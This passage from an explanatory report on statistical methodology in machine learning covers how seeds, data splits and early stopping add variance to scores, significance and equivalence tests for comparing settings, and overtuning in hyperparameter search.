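The reason for randomising more becomes clearer if $V$ is divided into $V_{\text{shared}}$, the variance due to the shared choices, and $V_{\text{fresh}}$, the rest. Two runs from the same experiment have only the shared part in common, so $\rho V = V_{\text{shared}}$ and

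$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = V_{\text{shared}} + \frac{V_{\text{fresh}}}{k}.$$

Redrawing another source of noise in each run moves its variance from the first term to the second, where averaging reduces it. The $k$ scores will look more scattered, but their average will vary less. If the source is kept fixed, its noise still affects the average, but the developer can't see it in the spread of the scores.

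The formula also implies that adding runs can lower the variance only towards $\rho V$, which is what $1/\rho$ fully independent runs would give. Bouthillier and colleagues compared an ideal experiment, which repeated the hyperparameter search for every run, with three kinds that needed less compute because they reused the hyperparameters from a single search. Each kind could use up to 100 runs.

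| What changed between runs | Number of ideal runs with the same precision |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 2 on the task where this worked best |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the hyperparameter search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

One hundred ideal runs took 1,070 hours of computing, while 100 runs of any of the three kinds that reuse one set of hyperparameters took 21 hours. Reusing hyperparameters biased the estimates by about the same amount for all three kinds. Randomising more sources of noise helped by lowering the variance.

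The running example behaves the same way. Ten seeds on one split are equivalent to $5.0/4.1 \approx 1.2$ independent runs, and ten runs on different splits are equivalent to $5.0/1.22 \approx 4.1$. Since all the splits come from one data set, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $5.0/0.8 \approx 6$ runs on fresh data.

Eve and colleagues tested the same contrast in a simulation, with a small neural network and 100 training examples. They measured only the noise from the limited test data. Training the network 20 times on one split reduced this noise as much as making the test set 2.1 times larger. Training it five times on one split was nearly as good, equivalent to a test set 1.9 times larger. Training it once on each of 20 splits was equivalent to a test set 6.7 times larger.

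### Has anyone isolated early stopping?

No published study appears to have measured how much of a score's variance comes from early stopping alone. Bouthillier and colleagues did not isolate it. Their BERT runs, for example, always lasted three epochs. Raste and colleagues list it among the random elements of a neural network but vary it together with the others. LeBaron and Weigend used it in every run, so they had no runs without it for comparison. Eve and colleagues treat it as part of the procedure they evaluate.

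Chang and colleagues come closest to measuring the noise from the validation examples alone. They kept finished training runs and test questions fixed and varied only the validation examples used to pick the checkpoint. On commonsense questions, choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on 1,024 validation examples instead of 32 raised the selected model's accuracy by 0.87 points on average. An unlucky choice of checkpoint from a very small validation set can thus noticeably lower accuracy. But they report only average accuracy, not how much it varied from one validation set to another.

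*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) describes a case where the stopping rule seems to have caused most of the variation between seeds. Three runs of an image model with the same configuration and stopping rule ended at epochs 145, 220 and 290, and their final accuracies differed by up to 5.6 points. Yet their learning curves were nearly identical. At epoch 144, one of the longer runs had reached 82.9% accuracy, close to the 82.5% at which another run finished. The curves had no clear peak, and each run ended when small fluctuations happened to produce 25 epochs without improvement. Other models in the paper, whose curves levelled off within the time allowed, differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 points between seeds.

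A wide range of stopping epochs did little harm in the model Tanveer and colleagues trained, but it can produce large differences if accuracy is still rising slowly.

Variation between checkpoints can also obscure the differences that a benchmark is supposed to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines scores for sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. The data cover four variants, with three seeds per variant and nine checkpoints per run. On two standard measures, differences between the variants accounted for only 9% and 10% of the variance, and the rest came from seeds and checkpoints. Some of that share may be noise too, because even four identical variants would have slightly different averages over three seeds. The noise from early stopping may be smaller than the variance between checkpoints, because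 a stopping rule does not pick a checkpoint at random and a good one may avoid most of this variation.

### An experiment that would isolate it

A crossed experiment combines every level of one factor with every level of another, so researchers can estimate how the factors interact. For example, in *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of agent to find a ball in small grid worlds, using 30 seeds for each kind. He tested every agent on the same 64 maps and repeated each test three times with new random actions. He could then estimate separate variances for seeds, maps, combinations of seed and map, and the randomness of the test.

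The number of seeds needed depended heavily on the measure. About ten seeds per kind of agent were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, 76% of the variance between seeds was evaluation noise, and detecting a 10-point difference would take about 100 seeds.

The same approach would work for early stopping, with stopping sets in place of maps:

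1. The experimenter draws several splits. Each has a training set, a large test set and a pool of other examples many times larger than a normal stopping set.
2. On each split, they train with several seeds for a fixed number of epochs, long enough to go well past the best one, and save the predictions of every checkpoint on the pool and the test set.
3. They draw many stopping sets of normal size from the pool.
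4. They apply the stopping rule to every combination of training run and stopping set, and record the test accuracy of the checkpoint it selects.
5. They also record each run's accuracy at one fixed epoch, chosen in advance on other runs.

Only the second step needs training. *Don't stop me now* distinguishes choosing a checkpoint after a run of fixed length from stopping the run when it meets a criterion. The experimenter can use saved predictions to simulate both methods on the same runs, even when a patience rule would have ended training much earlier.

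On one split, let $y_{jb}$ be the test accuracy with seed $j$ and stopping set $b$. The model is

$$y_{jb} = \mu + a_j + s_b + (as)_{jb}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average on this split. The seed effect $a_j$ is large if a run does well with every stopping set. The stopping-set effect $s_b$ is large if a stopping set ends all the runs too early or too late. The interaction $(as)_{jb}$ is large if a stopping set happens to lead to the choice of a poor checkpoint in one run but not in the others.

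With $J$ seeds and $B$ stopping sets, the experimenter calculates three mean squares. A dot marks an index that has been averaged over:

$$MS_a = \frac{B\sum_j(\bar y_{j\cdot}-\bar y)^2}{J-1}, \qquad MS_s = \frac{J\sum_b(\bar y_{\cdot b}-\bar y)^2}{B-1},$$

$$MS_{as} = \frac{\sum_{j,b}(y_{jb}-\bar y_{j\cdot}-\bar y_{\cdot b}+\bar y)^2}{(J-1)(B-1)}.$$

The averages for each seed still contain some interaction, so the estimates subtract it:

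$$\hat\sigma^2_{as} = MS_{as}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_a = \frac{MS_a - MS_{as}}{B}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_s = \frac{MS_s - MS_{as}}{J}.$$

Averaging these estimates over the splits gives the typical size of each component. With the stopping set fixed, training noise is $\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_{as}$. Subtracting the variance between seeds at the fixed epoch gives the variance that early stopping adds. In the running example, this would be 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The difference could also be negative. If some seeds lead to overfitting much sooner than others, early stopping can keep those runs from overfitting and make the results more alike.

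The pool has to be large because stopping sets drawn from a small pool would overlap, and the estimate of $\sigma^2_s$ would then be too low. The test set also has to be large, because two checkpoints that are equally accurate on new data can score differently on a small test set, and the experiment would count this difference as stopping noise.

Ten splits with ten seeds each would require 100 full-length training runs, far fewer than the 2,100 that Dodge and colleagues did to study seeds in fine-tuning.

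## How large must a difference between two settings be before it counts?

How large a gap between two scores must be to count depends on how much the gap would vary if the developer repeated the whole comparison. The gap can vary much less than either score when both settings are scored on the same split, because an easy or hard split tends to shift both scores by similar amounts.

### What pairing cancels

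In a paired comparison, the developer scores settings A and B on the same splits and analyses the differences. On a split $D$, the difference is

$$d = \Delta + \big(u_A(D) - u_B(D)\big) + (e_A - e_B),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap in average accuracy, $u_A(D)$ and $u_B(D)$ are the two settings' split effects, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the training noise in the two runs. Suppose that both settings have the same split variance $V_{\text{split}}$ and training variance $V_{\text{train}}$, that their split effects have correlation $r$, and that their training noise is independent. The formula for the variance of a difference then gives

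$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = 2(1-r)\,V_{\text{split}} + 2V_{\text{train}}.$$

In the running example, the split variance is 4.0 and the training variance is 1.0. With a correlation of 0.9, one paired difference has a variance of 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.67 points. If the developer had scored each setting on its own data, the variance would be 10.0 and the standard deviation 3.16 points.

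Pairing removes nine tenths of the split noise but none of the training noise, so the share of variance due to training noise rises from 20% for a single score to 71% for a paired difference. The share due to early stopping rises from 8% to 29%. With a deterministic model, the only noise left would be the 0.8 from the split.

A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for similar models. It was 0.936 between LeBaron and Weigend's networks and their linear model. The correlation would be lower for two settings that do poorly on different examples. If it were 0.5, the variance of a paired difference would be 6.0.

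### How many pairs a comparison needs

The usual significance test calls a gap real if the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there is no true gap, this happens 5% of the time. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a gap that does exist. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean only 20% of the time. With $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d)/n}$, so

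$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a true gap of one point, the running example gives:

| Comparison | Variance of one difference | Runs needed per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Each setting on its own data | 10.0 | 79 |
| Both settings on the same splits | 2.8 | 22 |
| Same splits, number of epochs fixed in advance | 2.0 | 16 |

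If the number of epochs is fixed at a value that suits both settings, six fewer pairs are needed. If the gap were half a point instead of one point, every figure in the last column would be four times as large. The formula assumes the variance is known, but estimating it from the pairs requires about two more pairs.

With 22 pairs, the standard error is 0.36 points, so an average difference of 0.7 points is significant. With one pair, the difference would have to be at least 3.3 points, even if the developer already knew the standard deviation. The 0.8-point difference between the two learning rates at the start is well within the noise of a single pair.

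### Why sharing a seed cancels little

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend using the same training seeds, as well as the same splits, for both settings. They expect this to help little when the architectures differ, but to do no harm. If sharing a seed gave the two runs' training noise a correlation of $q$, the training part of the variance of their difference would fall from $2V_{\text{train}}$ to $2(1-q)V_{\text{train}}$.

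We have little reason to expect a large $q$ in neural networks. Two learning rates give different weights after the first step, and even tiny differences in weights can lead to different networks. If the widths differ, the same seed doesn't produce the same initial weights. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance in the running example would fall only from 2.8 to 2.6.

Knopov and Shvai paired runs that used the same seed and found correlations from −0.51 to +0.80 between the paired results. For small image classifiers, the correlation was −0.23 when comparing two optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights) and −0.44 when comparing two activation functions. A negative correlation makes the difference between settings noisier than it would be with unrelated seeds. But these two correlations each came from only ten pairs of runs, too few to distinguish them from zero.

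The correlation between paired runs was +0.48 in a comparison of two learning rates for fine-tuning BERT to classify film reviews. Both runs in each pair started from the same pretrained model, one of 25 that other researchers had trained from different seeds. They therefore shared the result of a long training run, which is much more than a common list of random numbers.

### Why overlapping splits make the comparison weaker

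Twenty-two independent pairs would require 22 separate data sets. A developer usually has one and has to split it repeatedly. In the running example, the effects of two splits of the same data have a correlation of 0.2. If the same holds for the difference between two settings' split effects, the average over $k$ splits has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = 0.2 \times 0.8 + \frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 2.0}{k} = 0.16 + \frac{2.64}{k}.$$

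With 22 splits, the standard error is 0.53 points instead of 0.36, and the power to detect a one-point gap falls from 80% to 47%. Even with unlimited splits, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the power 71%, so the developer could reliably detect only gaps of 1.1 points or more. Detecting a one-point gap with 80% power would require more data.

These figures assume that the developer knows the true standard error. The usual way of estimating it from overlapping splits causes a further problem.

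### The naive t-test and its correction

The naive test treats the differences $d_1,\dots,d_J$ from $J$ random splits as independent. It divides their average by an estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{s^2/J}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(d_j-\bar d)^2.$$

In 1998, Dietterich described this test as the most popular in machine learning. It is flawed because $s^2$ measures only how much the splits differ from one another, which leaves out any chance effect common to all of them.

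With 22 splits in the running example, two equally good settings test as different about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Adding splits raises this rate, because the estimated standard error shrinks towards zero while the true one stays above 0.4. With enough splits, almost any two settings will test as different.

The correction proposed by Nadeau and Bengio follows from the variance of correlated differences. If one difference has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, then $s^2$ is on average $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, while the average difference has variance $\rho\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\sigma^2/J$. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

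$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = \frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The naive test leaves out the last term. With $n_1$ training examples and $n_2$ test examples, their approximation for $\rho$ is the test fraction, $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, which turns the missing term into $n_2/n_1$. The corrected resampled t-test is therefore

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2}},$$

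with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. For 30 splits with a third of the data held out, the corrected standard error is four times the naive one. If the approximation is right in such a case, the naive test finds a difference between equally good settings about 61% of the time.

Nadeau and Bengio tried the tests on a letter-recognition task. They drew 500 data sets of 300 examples each and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. They set the intended rate of false positives, meaning differences found where none exist, at 10%. They called the naive test's actual rate "ridiculously high". The corrected test's rate stayed close to 10% or slightly below it, and using more than 15 splits hardly increased the test's power.

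The correction can also be too strong. In the running example, most of the variance in a difference comes from training noise, which is new in every run, so the true correlation between differences is 0.06 rather than the 0.2 that the correction assumes. With 22 splits, the corrected test would require an average difference of about 1.8 points, and its power to detect a one-point gap would be below 10%. The test is reasonable when most of the noise comes from the limited number of test examples, but poor for unstable networks.

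### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich took a different approach. The developer divides the data at random into two halves, trains both settings on one half and tests them on the other, and then swaps the halves. Doing this five times, with a new division each time, gives ten differences $d_i^{(1)}$ and $d_i^{(2)}$ and takes ten training runs per setting. With $\bar d_i$ as the average of the two differences from division $i$, the statistic is

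$$\tilde t = \frac{d_1^{(1)}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i^2}}, \qquad s_i^2 = \big(d_i^{(1)}-\bar d_i\big)^2 + \big(d_i^{(2)}-\bar d_i\big)^2,$$

which approximately follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

The numerator of $t$ uses only one of the ten differences. In early experiments with ordinary cross-validation, Dietterich found that the average over the folds was occasionally far off, because the folds are correlated, and that this made $t$ falsely large. Using a single difference solved the problem. Five repetitions were a compromise, since the variance estimate is noisy with fewer and its parts are too closely related with more.

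The test has low power. For a significant result, the first difference must be about 2.6 times the estimated standard deviation, or 4.3 points with the noise of the running example. Both settings also train on only half the data, which may change which of them is better. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning*, noticed that the result can depend on which difference happens to come first, and proposed combining several statistics into one test. In simulations, the combined test produced fewer false positives and had more power than the original.

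In Dietterich's own experiments, the 5×2 test had an acceptable false positive rate. A t-test over the folds of one cross-validation produced somewhat too many false positives, and the naive test over random splits produced so many that Dietterich advises never using it.

If the developer can afford only one training run per setting, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test. It looks only at the test examples on which the two models disagree. If $n_A$ examples are wrong only under A and $n_B$ only under B, the difference is significant when

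$$\frac{(|n_A-n_B|-1)^2}{n_A+n_B} > 3.84.$$

Suppose the models with 81.2% and 82.0% accuracy were scored on 1,000 examples, so that one makes eight more errors than the other. If they disagree on 40 examples, McNemar's statistic is 49/40, or 1.2. The difference would be significant only if they disagreed on 12 examples or fewer. Even a significant difference would show only that one trained model is better, not that its learning rate is. Nadeau and Bengio found that a closely related test produced too many false positives in the letter-recognition experiments.

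### Three decision rules compared

Many researchers skip formal tests and trust any improvement that looks large enough. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated this practice with the noise levels they had measured on their five tasks. They varied the true gap between two procedures A and B and applied three rules:

- Single run. A is better if its score exceeds B's by about two standard deviations of a single score. They chose this threshold to match the typical improvement in published work.
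- Average difference. The rule uses the same threshold but applies it to averages over 50 runs of each procedure.
- Probability of outperforming. This is the probability that A scores higher than B in a randomly chosen pair of runs, and they estimate it by the share of pairs that A wins. A is better if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5 and extends above 0.75.

They counted a false negative whenever a rule missed a procedure that really wins more than 75% of pairs.

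| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average difference | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs misses more real improvements than looking at one because the threshold is fixed. If the scores are normally distributed, a procedure that is better by two standard deviations wins 92% of independent pairs. A procedure that wins 80% or 90% of them has a smaller advantage, and an average over 50 runs measures that advantage precisely enough to place it below the threshold almost every time. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that a t-test avoids this by adjusting the threshold to the noise and the number of runs. The problem they found is with fixed thresholds rather than with averaging itself.

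The probability of outperforming also depends on the noise. In the running example, a setting that is one point better wins 73% of paired comparisons but only 62% of comparisons on separate data. Steadier training would raise both figures without changing the gap in expected risk. The setting that wins more often can also have the lower average, as the comparison of BERT with XLM-RoBERTa showed. The measure suits a developer who will train once and wants the better result in most cases.

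The 0.75 threshold is a convention that worked well on the five tasks, and the rule does not require strong evidence that A reaches it. For example, A passes if it wins 20 of 29 pairs (69%), which gives a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.86.

Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that 29 runs per procedure are enough to detect a 0.75 probability that a run of procedure A beats a run of procedure B, with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives. Detecting a probability of 0.6 takes about 180 runs, and 0.55 takes more than 700. Their formula is for a test that compares every run of A with every run of B. A developer who only counts wins within pairs needs about 40 runs per procedure to detect 0.75. These error rates apply to two procedures chosen in advance, and they rise if the developer first picks the best of many.

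### What three seeds can show

Many researchers can afford only a few runs. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a strict rule for this situation. The researcher trains the old and new versions with the same few seeds and computes the difference for each seed. An improvement counts only if it passes two checks:

1. A bootstrap interval for the average difference lies above zero. To compute it, a program repeatedly draws from the observed differences with replacement and records how much their average varies.
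2. A sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. This test asks how often an average at least as far from zero would arise if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

Du tried the rule on two image tasks and one news-classification task, using three seeds and changes to training that raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points. None of the improvements was significant under the rule. Under an ordinary unpaired t-test, two were significant, both on the news task, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.003.

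But with three seeds, no difference could have been significant under this rule. Three differences have only $2^3 = 8$ combinations of signs, and at least two of them (the observed one and its mirror image) are as extreme as the data, so the p-value can never be below 2/8, or 0.25. With five seeds the minimum is 0.0625, so a researcher needs at least six to get a significant result. The result does not show that the two improvements that were significant under the t-test were false.

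A bootstrap interval based on only three differences is too narrow. It can't extend beyond the smallest and largest of them, so it excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. That happens a quarter of the time when the two settings are equally good.

Du also compared identical versions to check for false positives and found a difference of exactly zero. This was inevitable, because two identical programs with the same seed produce the same model. A proper check would give them different seeds.

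### "No difference shown" and "shown to be equal"

A non-significant result can mean that two settings perform almost equally well or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Zaveri (2026) reports a careful example in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. Zaveri trained image classifiers on pictures from several known sources, tested them on pictures from a new one, and compared two rules for choosing among 64 hyperparameter settings. One rule chose the setting with the best validation accuracy on the known sources combined. The other preferred settings that also did consistently well on known sources left out of training.

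The more elaborate rule's settings were on average 0.10 points better on 14 new sources from two collections, with both collections weighted equally. The 95% interval ran from −0.69 to 0.96 points. Zaveri concludes that this result neither confirms an improvement nor shows that the rules are equally good.

The study retrained both selected settings with the same five seeds for each new source. In 11 of the 14 cases, the sign of the difference between them changed from seed to seed. For another selection rule, it changed in 10 of the 12 cases where the rule picked a different setting from the simple one. Every training run had exactly 200 steps, so early stopping played no part.

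If the settings were equally good, five independent differences would include both signs 94% of the time, or in about 13 of 14 cases. The observed counts are only slightly lower. But mixed signs don't rule out a gap. In the running example, where one setting is a point better, five paired differences would still include both signs about 80% of the time.

To show that two settings are practically equal, the developer needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual test by assuming that the settings differ by at least some margin $\delta$. The developer chooses $\delta$ before the experiment as the smallest difference that would matter. The developer can reject the assumption at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because the test checks each of the two bounds separately at the 5% level.

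This usually takes at least as many runs as finding a difference of the same size. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way. If the true gap is zero, the average difference stays within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, the margin therefore has to be at least 2.93 standard errors, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{8.56\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}.$$

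In the running example, it would take 24 independent pairs to show that two identical settings are equal to within one point, and 96 for half a point.

Knopov and Shvai developed this approach after one of them had compared two ways of training an image model with two runs each. The average AUC differed by less than 0.006, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, far beyond the chosen margin of 0.01. With that much noise, two runs of each method had only about a 3% chance of showing equality, even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 12 runs of each, or 42 if the true difference were as large as the observed one.

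They also applied the test to existing collections of trained models. The results show that "different" and "practically equal" are not opposites:

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in accuracy | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Shown equal to within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers, small image classifier | 10 | −0.02 points | −0.80 to 0.77 | No | Yes |
| Two learning rates, BERT on MNLI (393,000 training sentence pairs) | 25 | 0.40 points | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
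| Two learning rates, BERT on film reviews | 25 | 0.84 points | 0.67 to 1.01 | Yes | No |
| One or two million pretraining steps, BERT on RTE | 5 | 4.0 points | −1.3 to 9.4 | No | No |

On MNLI, where the task, as in RTE, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the lower learning rate is almost certainly better, but by less than half a point. On RTE, the five pairs don't show which learning rate is better. All these conclusions concern accuracy on fixed test sets, so they leave out the uncertainty from drawing other test examples.

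A developer planning such a test needs to estimate the variance, but a small pilot experiment often gives too low a figure. Knopov and Shvai tested this on 1,000 networks that differed only in their seeds. They used five runs per method to calculate how many more they would need for 80% power, then drew that many new runs. The actual power was only 60% to 66%. Replacing the pilot's variance with a cautious upper estimate raised the power to 78% to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs in total.

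Occasional failed runs can also make two settings look equal when they are not. Suppose two settings are equally accurate except that one fails in 10% of its runs and then scores 40 points lower. Its average is four points worse, but there is a 59% chance that five runs will include no failure, and the test may then show no difference between the settings.

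## What goes wrong when the best of many settings is picked?

A developer who tries many hyperparameter settings and keeps the one with the best score will usually overestimate how good that setting is. Every score depends partly on luck, and a setting is more likely to come first if luck raised its score. The winning score is therefore too high on average, even if each score would be unbiased on its own.

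### How far luck puts the winner ahead

Suppose the developer in the running example trains 50 settings once each on the same split, and all 50 are equally good. As in a paired comparison, most of the split noise cancels. A tenth of the split variance (0.4) and the training variance (1.0) remain for each setting, giving a total variance of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.18 points.

The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score will therefore be about $2.25 \times 1.18 \approx 2.7$ points above the true level that the settings share, after allowing for how easy or hard the split is for all of them.

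| Equally good settings tried | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Average lead in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.6 points |

The lead grows slowly with the number of settings and in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. If every run ended at the same fixed epoch, the variance would fall from 1.4 to 1.0, and the best of 50 settings would lead by 2.25 points.

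Unequal amounts of tuning can make one method look better than another. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) gives the example of a method with one tuning parameter and a best validation error of 0.1, and another with five parameters and a best error of 0.06. The second method is not necessarily better, because its extra parameters give it more chances of a low error by luck. In the running example, a method with 50 tries would look 1.3 points better than an equally good method with five tries.

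The error can be much larger in small data sets. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) describes a case from Reunanen in which leave-one-out cross-validation (one example per fold) picked a classifier for sonar signals. The classifier had a cross-validation error of 3% but a test error of 25%.

### A contest among checkpoints within the contest among settings

With early stopping, each setting's score is already the best of several checkpoint scores. If the developer uses the same examples to decide when to stop and to compare settings, a search over 50 settings with 20 checkpoints each picks the best of 1,000 scores. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the search has far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a lucky score, but more than 50.

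Picking the best checkpoint in each run and picking the best setting can also make each other's problems worse. In the parabola model of early stopping, a stopping set that tilts a run's error curve by $a$ lowers the reported minimum by $a^2/(2c)$ and raises the true error of the chosen checkpoint by the same amount. Suppose that 50 settings have the same true curve and differ only in their tilts. The setting with the lowest reported error is then the one with the steepest tilt, so its chosen checkpoint has the highest true error of the 50.

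With the values used earlier, $a^2/(2c)$ averages a quarter of a point. The largest of 50 independent values averages about 6.5 times as much, or 1.6 points. On average, the selected setting's reported error is then 1.6 points below the best achievable error and its true error is 1.6 points above it. This gap of 3.2 points compares with an average of half a point for a single stopped run.

This is an extreme case. Other noise also affects which setting wins, and a shared stopping set would bias many of the curves in similar ways. Scoring the chosen checkpoints on a separate comparison set would remove the optimism that comes from picking each setting's best checkpoint, and a badly chosen checkpoint would then lower its setting's score. The highest of the 50 comparison scores would still be partly due to luck.

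### A score that is too high and a choice that is poor

Optimism does not affect the choice if it is the same for every setting. When all 50 settings are equally good, the winner's score is 2.7 points too high, but no other setting would have been a better choice.

Now suppose the settings' true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The scores then have a variance of 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4, and the best of 50 scores is on average 3.5 points above the mean. Only 1.0/2.4 of this lead, or 42%, is real, so the chosen setting is about 1.5 points better than a randomly chosen one. The setting with the highest true accuracy would be 2.25 points better than average, so the developer loses about 0.8 points because of noise in the scores.

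Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define separate measures for these problems. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the settings in the order the search tries them, and let $\mathrm{val}(\lambda)$ and $\mathrm{test}(\lambda)$ be a setting's validation error and true error. The incumbent $\lambda^*_t$ is the setting with the lowest validation error among the first $t$. Then

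$$\text{meta-overfitting} = \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \mathrm{val}(\lambda^*_t),$$

$$\text{overtuning} = \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}),$$

$$\text{test regret} = \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s \le t}\mathrm{test}(\lambda_s).$$

Meta-overfitting is the amount by which the winning setting's score is better than its true error warrants. Overtuning compares the true error of the final choice with that of the settings that led earlier in the search, so it measures what the developer lost by continuing. Test regret compares the final choice with every setting tried. True error here means the error of a model trained on the data at hand, not an average over training samples.

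For example, a search might try these four settings:

| Order | Validation error | True error | Incumbent when tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 21.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 18.0% | 19.0% | Yes |
| 3 | 18.5% | 18.0% | No |
| 4 | 17.0% | 20.0% | Yes |

The search ends by choosing the fourth setting. Meta-overfitting is 3.0 points, overtuning is 1.0 because the second setting was better, and test regret is 2.0 because the third was better still. If every validation error had been exactly three points below the true error, meta-overfitting would still be 3.0, but the search would have chosen the third setting, with no overtuning or regret.

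Validation scores can rank settings well overall and still miss the best one. Zaveri measured this on eight image tasks, with 64 settings for each. The rank correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on a new source of images averaged 0.87, yet the chosen setting was on average 0.94 points worse than the best of the 64. Recognising poor settings is easier than ordering the few best ones. The true gap was probably somewhat smaller, because the best of 64 measured accuracies, each averaged over only two seeds, is partly due to luck.

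### How often does tuning go too far?

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of hyperparameter searches. They divided the overtuning in each search by the largest improvement of any incumbent over the first setting. In the four-setting example, this relative overtuning is 1.0/2.0 = 0.5, so the search lost half of what it had gained. A value above 1 means the final choice was worse than the first or default setting.

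About 60% of searches had no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of searches and above 1 in about 10%. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, since dividing by such a small gain would give meaningless values.

The true errors were also estimates from finite test sets, which probably makes overtuning look more common than it is. If the final choice and an earlier incumbent are equally good, the earlier one does better on the test set about half the time, which counts as overtuning.

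The amount of overtuning varied widely across the collections. One had almost none, while two had it in more than half of their searches and severe overtuning in more than 15%. One of these two came from Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), who tested in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* whether drawing new splits for every setting helps.

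### What makes overtuning more likely

Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 of these searches in more detail, all with fixed splits. Each search tried 500 random settings of one of four learners on one of ten two-class data sets. The learners were Elastic Net (a linear model with two kinds of penalty), a neural network, and two gradient-boosting programs, XGBoost and CatBoost.

They fitted a model that predicts the odds of any overtuning, meaning the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. A coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$, so CatBoost's coefficient of 1.61 means its odds were $e^{1.61} \approx 5.0$ times those of Elastic Net.

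| Change | Odds of overtuning multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Elastic Net → CatBoost | 5.0 |
| Elastic Net → XGBoost | 3.8 |
| Elastic Net → neural network | 3.3 |
| One holdout split → five holdout splits | 0.77 |
| One holdout split → five-fold cross-validation | 0.75 |
| One holdout split → five-fold cross-validation, five times | 0.62 |
| 500 examples → 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 examples → 5,000 | 0.53 |
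| Accuracy → log loss | 1.2 |
| Accuracy → AUC | 2.1 |

Odds ratios can make effects look larger than they are. For a typical data set with 500 examples, one holdout split and accuracy as the measure, the model's estimated chance of overtuning at the end of the search is 34% for Elastic Net and 72% for CatBoost. With 5,000 examples and five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, these chances fall to 15% and 46%. Figures that combine several effects assume that the effects multiply, because the model has no interactions.

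Longer searches raised the odds less than one might expect. The odds rose to about 2.4 times their starting level after about 380 settings and then levelled off.

Overtuning was more likely with log loss (which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily) and AUC than with accuracy, but when it occurred, it was smaller relative to the gains from tuning. This may be because two models often get the same number of test examples right but hardly ever have exactly the same log loss or AUC. Tiny differences would then count as overtuning with log loss and AUC, but the models would tie on accuracy.

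The ranking of the learners also depends on the measure. When overtuning occurred, CatBoost's relative overtuning was typically about 15 times Elastic Net's and much higher than the neural network's. But the neural network had the highest test regret, 0.012 above Elastic Net's, while CatBoost's was 0.007 above Elastic Net's. Relative overtuning can look very large for a learner that gains little from tuning.

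### Why Elastic Net's low rate doesn't show that determinism helps

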